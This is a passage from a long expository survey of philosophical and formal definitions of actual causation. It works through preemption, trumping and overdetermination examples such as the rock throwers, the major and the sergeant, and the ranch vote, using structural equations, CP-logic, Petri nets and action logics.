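The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions, and most of their papers criticise rival accounts for failing to separate the two cases. To apply their latest definition, we leave open whether the cause and the effect occurred, keep as many of the other actual facts as we can, and check whether the effect follows once we add the cause. With the assassins, we can keep the fact that the supervisor didn't shoot and still leave open whether the trainee did, if we drop the fact that the supervisor was ready. With the train, the fact that it didn't go left already implies that the engineer sent it right, so we can't keep that fact. However, this difference depends on the node A, because the train has the same equations as the assassins if we add a node for whether the left-hand track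 is open.

In their more recent papers, Andreas and Günther therefore allow us to drop such a fact only if it is more deviant than its opposite. A plan to murder somebody violates a moral norm, so we may drop it. Beckers replies with a sequel in which the victim reaches hospital and a trainee surgeon operates successfully, while a supervisor stands by to operate if the trainee can't. The supervisor's readiness violates no norm, so we may not drop it, and under the recent definitions the trainee didn't cause the patient to survive. Yet the equations are the same as in the assassin example, and it seems just as clear that the trainee was the cause. Beckers also proves that Andreas and Günther's latest definition, which they present as an alternative to counterfactual accounts, is equivalent to a counterfactual one.

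Lee and Bareinboim put the disagreement in terms of three test cases. According to them, no earlier definition that uses only the equations handles all three:

| Definition | Is the switch a cause? | Is Suzy's throw a cause when her rock is first? | Is each throw a cause in a tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only as part of the pair under the modified version |
| Beckers and Vennekens | No | No | Yes |
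| Beckers (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim | No | Yes | Yes |

Beckers and Vennekens' definition gives a "no" for Suzy's throw on the refined network, in which her hit blocks Billy's, because her not throwing would have helped to produce the shattering by leaving the way clear for Billy. On their own arrival network, her throw is a cause.

Lee and Bareinboim's definition has three parts. First, when we change the candidate cause, we may also set other variables to any values, as long as changing the candidate wouldn't change those variables, and the effect must fail only when we make all the changes together. Second, there must be a path from the candidate to the effect on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause. Third, the alternative to the candidate must not pass the first two tests.

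In the refined network, Billy's throw (BT) is the only variable that stays the same when we remove Suzy's throw, so it is the only one we can set. If we set both throws to 0, the bottle survives, and neither change is enough alone. Suzy's hit (SH) lies on the path, changes from 1 to 0, and is itself a cause, so her throw is a cause. The bottle also survives if we remove Billy's throw and set SH to 0. But Billy's hit (BH) is 0 both before and after these changes, so the path through it fails the test. In the switch case, changing the engineer's act changes both tracks, so we have no variable left to set, and the train arrives either way.

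They concede that their definition doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause in the version of early preemption in which Billy throws only if she doesn't, because changing her throw changes every other variable. They say this model has the structure of a switch. To recover the usual verdict, they suggest either recording in the variable BS who broke the bottle, which Halpern and Pearl thought close to cheating, or treating Billy's choice as a free act that we may hold fixed, as some legal doctrines do. They also concede that their definition makes the bodyguard's antidote a cause of the victim's survival, and they leave the correction to a separate account of normality.

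A third way to recover the verdict is to give Billy's readiness to throw its own node. Suzy's throw doesn't influence his readiness, so we may set it to 0, and their algorithm then counts her throw as a cause. But the train example has the same equations once the open track has a node, so the engineer's act becomes a cause too. This supports Lee and Bareinboim's view that separating preemption from switching depends on modelling, not on the definition. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful.

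### Doing without the equations

Holding facts fixed doesn't require structural equations. Halpern and Pass propose that A is a cause of B if both are true and there is another true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. A must also be minimal. In the rock-throwing example, C is "Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle". If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock still hadn't hit, the bottle would have survived.

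One can evaluate such conditionals as Lewis does, by asking what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. This lets us treat beliefs as causes and reason backwards from an event to what must have led to it, which interventions rule out. Halpern and Pass prove that their account agrees with the modified definition in causal models if C must be one or more statements about the values of variables, joined by "and". *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) also translates Halpern's definition into Lewis's conditionals for models without cycles, which removes the need to search for a set of variables to hold fixed.

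The restriction on C is essential. Suppose C could be any true statement, such as "Billy threw or the bottle is intact", which is true because Billy threw. If he hadn't thrown and the statement were still true, the bottle would have to be intact, so his throw would pass the test. Any other event that happened, however irrelevant, would pass with a similar statement. Halpern and Pass can drop the equations, but they still have to limit which facts we may hold fixed, just as the modeller does by choosing the variables.

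## Models built from events

Most of these definitions work on the values of nodes, so the modeler has to choose nodes that record who was first, such as Billy's hit. In other formalisms, a model generates whole sequences of events, so order and blocking are already part of each history. But the model's rules usually allow either rock to arrive first, so we still need the history of the actual case to know who broke the bottle.

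### Causal laws that fire in sequence

Vennekens, Denecker and Bruynooghe (2009), in *CP-logic*, present a language of probabilistic causal laws. Each law has a condition and a list of possible effects with their probabilities. Beckers and Vennekens, in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, write the story of the two rocks in this language, with slightly worse aim for Billy:

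- Suzy throws.
- Billy throws.
- If Suzy throws, this breaks the bottle with probability 0.9.
- If Billy throws, this breaks the bottle with probability 0.8.

Every statement, such as "the bottle is broken", starts out false. A law can fire once its condition is true. It fires at most once, and all it can do is make a statement true. The possible histories form a tree that branches wherever a law has more than one outcome. In one tree Suzy's throw gets the first chance to break the bottle, and in another Billy's does:

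| Accurate throws | Probability | Who breaks the bottle if Suzy's law fires first | Who breaks it if Billy's fires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.72 | Suzy | Billy |
| only Suzy's | 0.18 | Suzy | Suzy |
| only Billy's | 0.08 | Billy | Billy |
| neither | 0.02 | nobody | nobody |

The bottle breaks with probability 0.98 in both trees. If it breaks, the probability that Suzy's rock broke it is 0.918 in the first tree and 0.184 in the second. Vennekens and colleagues prove that all the trees for a given set of laws give the same probabilities for the final state. They regard this as an advantage, because one can predict the outcome without knowing the order. Like the coarse network, the laws therefore don't specify which cause acted first. That order appears only in a tree, where one law fires before another.

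However, separate laws contain more information than the coarse table, because they imply that the two throws work independently. Given these laws, the probability that Suzy's rock broke the bottle depends only on the order. Laws fire one at a time, so Beckers and Vennekens add an extra law to let two causes act at the same moment.

Any Bayesian network translates into such laws, with one law for each row of each probability table. The laws also allow cycles, which Bayesian networks don't. In one example, angina causes pneumonia with probability 0.3 and pneumonia causes angina with probability 0.2. The cycle causes no problem because both illnesses start out absent, and neither can appear until something else causes one of them. A Bayesian network needs two extra nodes to represent the same behaviour.

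We can also intervene on a single law. Suppose that a kidney tumour leads to kidney failure with probability 0.1 and, independently, to a brain tumour with probability 0.1. Kidney failure kills with probability 0.9 and the brain tumour with probability 0.5. Dialysis deletes only the law that leads from kidney failure to death, which lowers the risk of death from 14% to 5%. In the bottle example, we can delete the law for Billy's rock but still let him throw, as if a net hung in the rock's path. The coarse network doesn't allow this kind of intervention, although Vennekens and colleagues acknowledge that adding an intermediate variable usually makes it possible.

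### When one law depends on another not firing

CP-logic represents prevention with laws that apply only if something has not happened. With such laws, the order in which laws fire can affect the prediction. In an example from Vennekens and colleagues, a patient with pneumonia receives treatment with probability 0.95, and untreated pneumonia causes fever with probability 0.7. If the treatment law fires first, the probability of fever is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. If the fever law fires first, it is 0.7, because nobody has treated the patient yet.

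Vennekens and colleagues restore a single answer, 0.035, by assuming that a law requiring something to be absent may fire only when that thing is certain to stay absent. They admit that the other order may be more realistic, since fever is one of the earliest symptoms of pneumonia, and they advise modellers to put times into the statements when the assumption doesn't fit.

The assumption doesn't help when two events can each prevent the other. Suppose the laws are that each child's rock hits if the other's has not. Each law can fire only once the other no longer can, so neither fires and the laws generate no history. The remedy is again to add time steps and the probability that each rock hits first.

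Vennekens and colleagues illustrate this with a main computer server, which accepts 60% of requests, and a backup, which takes any request that the main server hasn't already accepted. At each time step, if a server hasn't yet decided about a request, the main server decides with probability 0.2 and the backup with probability 0.8. The backup decides before the main server or at the same step 95% of the time, so about 57% of requests get handled by both servers. If the backup always waited for the main server to decide, as the assumption requires, no request would be handled twice. In cases like this, a modeller using CP-logic has to supply the same information about timing as somebody building a network with time steps.

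### Deleting the laws that came too late

Beckers and Vennekens define actual causes relative to one history. To test whether an event C caused an event E, they fix the outcome of each law that fired to what it was in that history and delete any laws they classify as irrelevant. They then remove C and check whether E might fail to happen. If no law is irrelevant, this is the but-for test.

In a definition they proposed in 2012, a law is irrelevant if it had not fired by the time the effect occurred, although it could have. When Suzy's rock arrives first, the law for Billy's rock is irrelevant, so we delete it. The bottle would then survive if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because Suzy's rock would still break the bottle without it.

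The choice of irrelevant laws matters more in their next example. An assassin poisons somebody's dinner, and the victim dies just before eating a dessert that a murderer has also poisoned. If the assassin had not acted, a backup might have. Say that the backup would have acted with probability 0.6, and that the murderer had a 0.5 chance of poisoning the dessert. The framework gives each definition's verdict as the probability that the victim would have survived without the assassin:

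| Definition | What it does with the murderer and the backup | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Keeps the poisoned dessert | 0 |
| Version of Hall's 2007 definition | Lets chance decide again whether there is poison in the dessert, and keeps the backup | 0.2 |
| The 2012 definition | Deletes the law for the dessert, and keeps the backup | 0.4 |
| Hall's "production" | Deletes the laws for both | 1 |

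Beckers and Vennekens think these numbers are answers to different questions, such as who was responsible or how to make murders less likely. That seems right, but only the last number matches the fact that the assassin's poison killed the victim. If the backup had been certain to act, the 2012 definition would give 0, and the assassin would not be a cause. Their later definition gives the same unusual result for early preemption when used with a timing.

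### Tokens and inhibitor arcs

A Petri net is a diagram of a process whose parts can compete or run side by side. It consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire if each of its input places holds a token. When it fires, it removes a token from each input place and puts one in each output place.

We can model the two rocks with four places: "Suzy's rock in flight", "Billy's rock in flight", "bottle whole" and "bottle broken". The first three start with one token each. The transition for Suzy's hit takes a token from "Suzy's rock in flight" and one from "bottle whole", and puts a token in "bottle broken". The transition for Billy's hit does the same with his rock. The two transitions compete for the only token in "bottle whole", so whichever fires first prevents the other from firing. The same net therefore covers both orders.

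An inhibitor arc represents prevention more directly. It runs from a place to a transition and stops the transition from firing while the place holds a token. We can give each child's hit its own output place, with an inhibitor arc from that place to the other child's hit. Without delays, the corresponding structural equations had two solutions, and the corresponding laws in CP-logic generated no history. The net avoids both problems because whichever hit fires first blocks the other.

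If both rocks arrive at the same moment, the result depends on the modeller's rule for firing transitions together. *Petri Nets and Higher-Dimensional Automata* (Amrane, Bazille and colleagues, 2025) discusses a net of this shape under two such rules. The stricter rule forbids this if one transition would produce a token that inhibits the other, so the rocks can never both hit. The more liberal rule allows it, because neither token exists yet when the transitions start. This net can therefore represent symmetric overdetermination only under the liberal rule.

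Inhibitor arcs also complicate the record of what happened. Cesco and Gorrieri (2021), in *A Decidable Equivalence for a Turing-complete, Distributed Model of Computation*, distinguish two reasons why an inhibiting place may be empty when a transition fires. Suppose a steel shutter in front of the bottle inhibits Suzy's hit. If somebody raises the shutter and her rock then hits, the raising is a cause of the hit, and Cesco and Gorrieri draw an "after" arc. If her rock hits before somebody lowers the shutter, they draw a "before" arc, which means that the hit had to come before the lowering but didn't cause it.

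The record of a run includes only transitions that fired, so it omits Billy's prevented hit. It does include an unused token for his rock, but we have to go back to the net to see what that token could have done. If we had used one place for all rocks in flight, one token would be left after Suzy's hit, and the usual rules wouldn't determine whose rock it represents. Other rules track where each token came from, but *On Causal Semantics of Petri Nets* (2021) says the general problem of defining causal runs for nets with several tokens in a place had been open for more than twenty years.

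Some nets use inhibitor arcs to represent ordinary causal order too. If one transition empties a place that inhibits another transition, the first has to fire before the second. *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) studies a class of such nets, with a condition that rules out transitions with several alternative causes. Either rock could cause the shattering, so we would need a separate shattering transition for each rock.

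Unlike a Bayesian network, a plain Petri net has no probabilities, so it shows that either rock can be first but not how likely each order is. Nets with inhibitor arcs can carry out any computation a computer can, so no algorithm can determine for every such net whether it can reach a given state. Such an algorithm does exist for nets without inhibitor arcs. This limitation doesn't matter for two rocks, since we can list all the states.

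### Rerunning a history without one event

Biologists often simulate how proteins interact by writing rules, each with a rate, and having a computer apply them at random, which produces a list of events. *Counterfactual Resimulation for Causal Analysis of Rule-Based Models*, by Laurent, Yang and Fontana, presents a method for working out what would have happened in such a simulation if one event had not occurred.

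Their example has a kinase, a protein that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, and a substrate, the protein it acts on. The two can bind, and while they are bound, the kinase can slowly attach a phosphate group to the substrate. They separate quickly unless the kinase has acquired a phosphate group of its own, in which case they stay bound much longer. In one simulated history, the two proteins bind and separate, the kinase acquires its phosphate group, the two bind again, and the substrate gets its phosphate group.

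An earlier method reduces such a history to the events that were logically necessary. Here that leaves only the second binding, because the substrate can get its phosphate group whether or not the kinase has one. But without its own phosphate group, the kinase would probably have released the substrate too soon.

To test this, Laurent and colleagues imagine that every possible event has a bell that rings at random times. When a bell rings, its event happens if the current state allows it. The ringing times correspond to the background variables of a structural model, and the rules to its equations. We then block the kinase's phosphate group and run the history again, keeping everything we can infer about the bells from the original history. If an event was possible at some moment and didn't happen, its bell can't have rung then. If an event is possible only in the rerun, we know nothing about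 its bell and have to draw new ringing times.

Quick separation is an event of this kind. If its rate is λ and the substrate got its phosphate group a time δ after the second binding, the proteins would have stayed together that long with probability e^(−λδ). If quick separation takes a tenth of a second on average and δ was one second, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. A fresh simulation from the moment before the blocked event would be simpler, but it would show what the kinase's phosphate group can do in general rather than what it did in this history.

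The method then compares the original history with the rerun and draws two kinds of arrow. One event enables a second event in the same history if it was the last to put some part of a protein into the state that the second event requires. One event prevents a second event in the other history if it was the last to change the relevant part away from that state, and nothing in the second event's history changes that part in the meantime. In the example, the kinase's phosphate group prevented a quick separation that would have prevented the substrate from getting its own phosphate group.

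Two preventions combine into a positive influence here, as with signed arrows, but these arrows connect particular events. Laurent and colleagues prove that if an event occurs only in the original history, a path with an even number of prevention arrows leads to it from a blocked event. The number is even because each prevention arrow crosses from one history to the other, and the path starts and ends in the original history.

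Suppose a rule says that a rock in flight breaks an intact bottle, and in one history Suzy's rock does so. If we block her throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle in the rerun, so we draw a prevention arrow from her hit to his. If we block Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock hits at the same moment as before, so we draw no arrow. The arrows therefore show who preempted whom. However, the bottle breaks in all of these histories, so whether it is broken still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw. The theorem explains why Suzy's hit is missing from the rerun, which is not the same as explaining why the bottle is broken.

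The reruns are fast. With 10,000 proteins of each kind and about 160,000 events, the program took at most 40% longer per event than an ordinary simulation. Blocking the first phosphate group that any kinase acquired removed 8 events on average and added about 18. But histories can contain many millions of events, and Laurent and colleagues have only tentative ideas about which ones are worth blocking, such as events that often come shortly before the outcome. These models also lack the tables of a Bayesian network, which let us calculate the probability of an effect directly or reason back to its causes, so we have to estimate probabilities by sampling many histories.

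### The action that brought the effect about

The situation calculus is a logic for reasoning about actions. A situation is a history of actions, and axioms determine when each action is possible and what it changes. For late preemption, the history is that Suzy throws, Billy throws, Suzy's rock arrives, and then Billy's rock arrives. A rock that arrives breaks the bottle if the bottle is still whole.

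The primary cause of an effect is the action that changed it from false to true, as long as no later action changed it back. Here that is the arrival of Suzy's rock. Her throw is an indirect cause, because it made the arrival possible. Billy's rock changed nothing. This simple rule works because the history already contains the order of the actions. Ties are a problem, because the history lists actions one at a time. If the rocks arrive together, we have to list one arrival first, and only that one counts as the primary cause.

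In *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, Shakil Khan, Asim Mehmood and Sandra Zilles extend the rule to quantities that change continuously between actions. Their example is a nuclear power plant whose core heats up by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened:

| Time in seconds | Event | Core temperature |
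|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 |
| 20 | Somebody measures the radiation | 800 |
| 26 | Somebody repairs the pipe | 1,400 |

The core passes the 1,000-degree limit at 22 seconds. The last action before that is the radiation measurement, which has no influence on the temperature. Khan and colleagues look for the conditions under which the core passes the limit, which are a ruptured pipe and failed cooling, and identify the primary cause as the action that completes them, the cooling failure.

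This notion of cause is narrow. The core would have reached only 685 degrees by 26 seconds without the cooling failure, and only 555 without the rupture, so both faults pass the but-for test. Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes in this setting for later work. They also note that if the pipe had been broken from the start and this alone had overheated the core, there would be no primary cause, because no action in the history would have started the heating.

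### A but-for test without the backups

Khan and colleagues also want to connect their definition with the but-for test, so they have to account for Billy's rock, which would break the bottle if Suzy's didn't. They replace the arrival of Suzy's rock with an action that does nothing, find the primary cause in the changed history, which is now the arrival of Billy's rock, and replace that as well. They repeat this until no primary cause is left, and the bottle is then intact.

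They prove in general that once we replace the primary cause and all the preempted actions in this way, either the effect no longer occurs or the remaining history is impossible. The theorem requires that none of the conditions that drive the effect held at the start.

But the procedure relies on the definition it is meant to support, using it to identify the primary cause and then the backups, and stopping when nothing more meets it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove their definition correct. They note that the theorem would also hold if we defined the cause as the last action in the history that does something. By that definition, the arrival of Billy's rock causes the shattering. Removing it makes the arrival of Suzy's rock the last action, and removing that too leaves the bottle whole, so Billy's rock passes the same test as Suzy's.

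The theorem shows that whenever the effect occurs in a possible history and none of its conditions held at the start, some action in that history is its primary cause under the definition. It doesn't show that this action is the right one.

The clause about impossible histories weakens the test further. Suppose the limit for the core is 600 degrees instead of 1,000. The core reaches it at 18 seconds, and the cooling failure is still the primary cause. Without that failure, the ruptured pipe alone would have heated the core to 600 degrees by about 23.6 seconds, so we replace the rupture too. But the history then includes the repair of a pipe that never broke, which the axioms don't allow, so the cooling failure passes the test whatever the temperature would have been.

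To count as independent evidence, a test would have to identify the backups without first naming the cause. The 2012 definition in CP-logic does this for the rocks because it deletes whatever had not yet fired when the bottle broke, and we can apply it to either child. This rule wouldn't remove the rupture, which happened ten seconds before the cooling failed. It is also doubtful that the rupture was only a backup, because it had already heated the core by 350 of the 650 degrees needed to reach the limit.

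## Trumping: when a rule decides which cause counts

In each case of preemption so far, something stops the backup. Either Billy never throws, or his rock arrives after the bottle has broken. *Trumping Preemption* (Schaffer 2000) presents cases in which nothing seems to stop the backup, yet most people would say it was not a cause.

### Spells and orders

Suppose a law of magic makes the enchantment at midnight match the first spell cast that day. At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn the prince into a frog, and at six in the evening Morgana casts the same spell. Nobody else casts a spell, and at midnight the prince turns into a frog. Unlike in the story about the king and the queen, Merlin's and Morgana's spells never fail here.

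In the other case, which Halpern and Pearl trace to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" at a corporal at the same moment, and the corporal charges. Orders from a higher rank trump orders from a lower one. Schaffer concludes that Merlin's spell and the major's order were causes and that Morgana's spell and the sergeant's order were not. Beckers reports that the majority share this intuition about the sergeant.

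Lewis's chains of dependence don't identify Merlin's spell as the cause. If Merlin hadn't cast it, Morgana's would have turned the prince into a frog, so a chain would need an event between noon and midnight on which the change depends. Collins points out that the story rules out such an event by stipulating that spells act at a distance. There is therefore no process between spell and change to cut off, either early or late.

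Quasi-dependence also fails here, because it counts Morgana's spell as a cause along with Merlin's. If we take Merlin away, the prince's change depends on her spell, and the events leading from her spell to the change are the same as in the original case. Billy's throw doesn't pass this test when Suzy's rock arrives first, because his rock never hits an intact bottle.

Comparing times fails too, because the prince changes at midnight whether one magician or both cast the spell.

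Collins thinks it would be hasty to dismiss the example as a fairy tale, because the magic only makes the causal structure clear, and for all we know some real causes work the same way.

### Nodes with more than two values

Let M be 1 if the major orders a charge and 0 if the major is silent. Let S be the same for the sergeant, and let C be 1 if the corporal charges and 0 if not. Then C = max(M, S), which has the same form as the coarse network for the two rocks. The major's rank doesn't appear in the equation because rank matters only when the orders differ, and here the only order either can give is to charge.

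Now let each officer order a charge, order a halt, or stay silent. In the equation that Beckers gives, C equals M if the major speaks, and otherwise it equals S:

| | Sergeant orders a charge | Sergeant orders a halt | Sergeant is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major orders a charge | charges | charges | charges |
| Major orders a halt | halts | halts | halts |
| Major is silent | charges | halts | no order to follow |

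The actual case is in the top left corner. Changing only the sergeant's order moves us along the top row, where the corporal charges in every column. Changing only the major's order moves us down the left column, where the corporal doesn't charge if the major orders a halt. So only the major's order passes the but-for test.

If the sergeant outranked the major, the table would differ in only two of its nine cells, where one officer orders a charge and the other orders a halt. Data on orders and charges can therefore show who outranks whom, as long as the officers sometimes give opposing orders. This is an advantage over the coarse network for the rocks, whose table is the same for every order of arrival.

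Adding values helps only if the effect depends on them. Halpern and Pearl give each magician three values: no spell, a frog spell in the morning, and a frog spell in the evening. The nodes now record who was first, but the order doesn't affect the outcome, because the prince becomes a frog if either magician casts a spell at either time. Their original definition counts both spells as causes. For the law to matter, the model has to allow different kinds of spells, such as frog and possum, and the prince has to become whatever the earlier spell specifies.

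The modeller also has to list the right values, because the priority in the table depends on which alternatives the list includes. Suppose the sergeant could have covered the major's mouth and shouted "Halt!". If we add this option to the sergeant's node, the sergeant's actual order passes the but-for test, because the corporal would not have charged if the sergeant had chosen it. Similarly, Billy's throw passes the test if the model lists shielding the bottle as an alternative to throwing.

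### Causation as influence

In 2000 Lewis proposed a theory that uses the same pattern. An alteration of an event is either the event exactly as it happened or a version that differs slightly in time or manner. In the definition Goh (2020) quotes, one event influences another if there is "a substantial range" of "not-too-distant alterations" of the first that would lead to different alterations of the second. Lewis counted an event as a cause if a chain of influence leads from it to the effect. The but-for test covers only whether the effect would have happened, while influence also covers when and how.

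For the rocks, this gives the usual verdict that Suzy's throw is the cause. If Suzy throws a little earlier or harder, the bottle shatters a little earlier or differently. Small changes to Billy's throw make almost no difference as long as his rock still arrives after hers.

Influence also distinguishes the magicians. If Merlin had cast a possum spell at noon, the prince would have become a possum, but if Morgana had cast one at six, he would still have become a frog. With ten kinds of spell, changing Merlin's to any of the other nine would change the result, and changing Morgana's never would. Morgana could have decided the result by casting her spell before noon, so the theory has to treat a shift of more than six hours as too distant an alteration to count.

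We can check for direct influence in a network by holding the other causes at their actual values and varying one, as we did by moving along the row and down the column of the table. With only two values per node, neither order has any influence.

Collins uses this to argue against Lewis, drawing on an idea from Jacob Rosen. Suppose Merlin knows only the frog spell and can cast it only at noon. If he doesn't cast it, Morgana's spell produces the same frog at midnight, so his spell has no influence. Yet the first spell decides the enchantment, and Collins thinks Merlin's is the cause. The same objection applies to early or late preemption if the backup would have produced the effect in exactly the same way and at the same time.

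Schaffer argues that influence isn't sufficient for causation either. In his example, Merlin's options are still limited, but Morgana could cast many different spells just before noon. Instead, she watches him in silence. What happens at midnight depends on what she does before noon, so her watching influences the enchantment, but Schaffer denies that it is a cause. Collins finds this example less clear, since one could say that she caused the enchantment by failing to cast a spell. He suggests that Lewis's own example of a meal that slows a poison is a counterexample, because the meal influences the death without causing it.

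### Running the definitions on the corporal

The modified definition gives the majority's verdict from the three-option table without an extra node. The major's order is a cause because it passes the but-for test. The sergeant's order isn't, because if the major's order stays as it was, the corporal charges whatever the sergeant does. The sergeant's order isn't part of a larger cause either, since the major's order is a cause by itself.

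The original and updated definitions also let us imagine that the major was silent. The corporal then charges if and only if the sergeant orders it, so the sergeant's order is a cause too. Halpern and Pearl accept this for what they regard as the most obvious model of the story. To represent trumping, they add a node SE for the sergeant's "effective" order:

- SE = S if the major is silent; otherwise SE = "none"
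- C = M if the major speaks; otherwise C = SE

In the actual case, SE is "none". If we silence the major and then return SE to "none", the corporal doesn't charge even though the sergeant orders it. The sergeant's order therefore fails the extra condition that also excludes Billy's throw.

| Network | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or silence | Each order | Only the pair |
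| Charge, halt or silence | Each order | The major's order |
| Charge, halt or silence, with a node for the effective order | The major's order | The major's order |

The test of the sergeant's order in the last row relies on a strange situation in which the major is silent, the sergeant shouts and the corporal does nothing. Halpern and Pearl suggest that the corporal might sense some interference from the major. Dyrkolbotn objects to similarly imagining that Billy's accurate rock misses, and prefers to treat BH = 0 as evidence that Billy's throw did not contribute. We can similarly treat SE as evidence that the sergeant's order had no effect.

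If we require such evidence, the modified definition excludes too much in the middle row. The sergeant's order would have made the difference if the major had been silent, and no node represents anything blocking it. By Dyrkolbotn's principle of presumption, the order counts as a cause until someone adds a node like SE. The modified definition rules it out only because the major could have ordered a halt, much as Jane's contribution does not count in the poisoning case because Julie could have given no poison.

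In the paper that introduced the updated definition, Halpern and Pearl also defined strong causes, for which the effect must still follow whatever values we give to the variables we are allowed to set. The major's order is a strong cause, because the corporal charges no matter what the sergeant says. The sergeant's order isn't, because the major might order a halt. Halpern and Pearl thought this notion too demanding, since if either of two matches would burn down a forest on its own, neither is a strong cause. Beckers thinks they had little basis for rejecting it, because the two matches together are a strong cause, and Halpern later treated parts of causes as causes.

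Beckers's recommended definition also excludes the sergeant's order as a cause, without an extra node. The major's order guarantees the charge by itself. Any set that includes the sergeant's order guarantees the charge only if it also includes the major's, which makes the sergeant's order superfluous.

*What caused what?* (2017) reaches the same verdict with an information-based measure, which gives the major's order a score of 1.17. This score follows if the nine combinations of orders are equally likely. The corporal charges in four of them, and the major orders the charge in three of those four. Learning that the corporal charged therefore raises the probability that the major ordered it from 1/3 to 3/4, a factor of 2.25, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.17. For the sergeant's order, the probability rises only to 1/2, a factor of 1.5, which gives 0.58. If the only options are charging and silence,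 both orders score 0.42.

Stephen Yablo's approach, as Collins describes it, holds a fact fixed, as Halpern's modified definition does. In the magicians example, the fact is that nobody cast a spell before Merlin did. If this had remained true and Merlin had cast no spell, the prince would not have become a frog. But Collins points out that this is a disguised "either-or" statement, because it means that either Merlin casts the first spell or nobody casts one. Yablo wants to allow only natural facts, and "either-or" statements are the obvious ones to exclude, as they were for Halpern and Pass.

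### A vote on the ranch

A written rule can also determine which causes count. Clark Glymour and colleagues describe five people on a ranch who vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay around the campfire. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins. If the first voter disagrees with all four others, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up.

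If the first voter had chosen the campfire, it would have won four to one, so the first vote passes the but-for test. If instead the second voter had chosen the campfire, the last four voters would have agreed on it, but the first voter would still have got the round-up. The second vote therefore fails the test, even though the first two voters' agreement decided the outcome. Halpern and Beckers think the second vote should count as a cause.

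| Definition | Causes of the round-up |
|---|---|
| Original and updated | All five votes |
| Modified | The first vote by itself; the second vote only together with any one of the campfire votes |
| Beckers (2021) | The first and second votes |

The original definition counts a vote for the campfire as a cause of the round-up for an odd reason. If the second voter had also chosen the campfire, the round-up would have won only because the last four voters were unanimous. Any one of the three people who actually voted for the campfire could then have broken that unanimity by switching to the round-up, and the majority would have chosen the campfire.

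Halpern says that only the first vote is a cause under the modified definition, whereas Beckers says that every vote is. They differ on whether part of a cause counts as a cause. The campfire wins if the second vote and one campfire vote both change, but not if only one of them does, so each such pair is a cause. Beckers takes the case as evidence for the 2021 definition, which gives the expected answer using only the votes and the outcome.

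Halpern proposes instead to add a node for each clause of the rule, recording whether the clause applies and which outcome it favours. In the actual vote, the clause about the first two voters applies, the clause about the last four doesn't, and the majority favours the campfire. If we hold the clause about the last four at "doesn't apply" and change the second vote, the majority decides and the campfire wins. The second vote is now a cause by itself, and the campfire votes are no longer part of any cause under the modified definition.

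But we can also write the rule so that the first voter decides, unless the second disagrees and at least one of the other three sides with the first, in which case the majority decides. This gives the same winner for all 32 possible combinations of votes. If the extra nodes follow this wording, one shows whether the exception applies and another shows what the majority wants. Changing the second vote then never changes the outcome, whichever nodes we hold fixed, because the exception still doesn't apply and the first voter still decides. The second vote is again only part of a cause. We can't tell from the votes and outcomes which set of nodes to use; we would need to know how the ranch actually counts its votes.

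### What the corporal was listening to

The corporal's table has the same limitation. It shows whose order wins when the officers disagree, but not whose order the corporal acts on when they agree. Halpern and Pearl imagine a corporal who first checks whether the two orders conflict and, if they don't, pays full attention to the sergeant, perhaps because the sergeant's dialect is clearer. They think it would then make perfect sense to call the sergeant the cause of the charge. If this corporal obeys the major when the orders conflict, and obeys whichever officer speaks when the other is silent, all nine cells of the table are the same as before.

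The definitions support Halpern and Pearl's verdict only in part. If the officers can only order a charge or stay silent, we can give this corporal a node for the major's effective order, which is "none" whenever the sergeant speaks. The model is then the earlier one with the names swapped, and the sergeant's order is the only cause. But if the major could have ordered a halt, the major's order passes the but-for test, because the corporal would have obeyed a halt that conflicted with the sergeant's order. All three definitions then count both orders as causes.

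For this reason Halpern and Pearl say they can't discuss trumping without specifying how it happens. They attribute the different verdicts to an ambiguity in the story, since each model describes a different way the corporal might direct attention. They don't think the need for more detail lets anyone pick a model for the verdict it gives. This seems right in the corporal's case, because someone could find out which officer the corporal was attending to.

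### Preemption or a tie?

Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, lists Christopher Hitchcock, L. A. Paul and Ned Hall among those who think that trumping is just overdetermination. Hitchcock's argument treats causal claims as comparisons between what happened and a specific alternative. The major's ordering a charge rather than a halt caused the corporal to charge rather than halt, while the same change in the sergeant's order would have made no difference. But if we compare each order with silence, neither made a difference, and each would have been enough without the other, so the case is ordinary overdetermination.

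A defender of trumping can reply that Suzy's throw also made no difference compared with not throwing, yet we still say that she broke the bottle. But we say so because her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't, so the defender needs to identify something in trumping cases that similarly distinguishes the cause from the other candidate.

Bernstein looks for trumping in a more ordinary device, a safe that responds at midnight to the first lock command it received that day. Remote control A sends a lock command at 6 a.m., remote control B sends one at noon, and the safe locks at midnight. Bernstein argues that the safe must work in one of two ways, and that neither is a new kind of preemption.

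The safe may decide early. It commits to A's command at 6 a.m., so B's command is inactive as soon as it arrives. Let RA and RB be 1 if the safe accepts the command from A or B, and let L be 1 if it locks:

- RA = A
- RB = min(B, 1 − RA)
- L = max(RA, RB)

These equations are the same as those of the refined network for the rocks, except that acceptance replaces a hit. The safe blocks B's command twelve hours before the safe locks, so this is early preemption. B's command could still serve as a backup if A's somehow failed. Bernstein compares it to a rock lying on the ground, programmed to leap up and break the window if another rock fails to.

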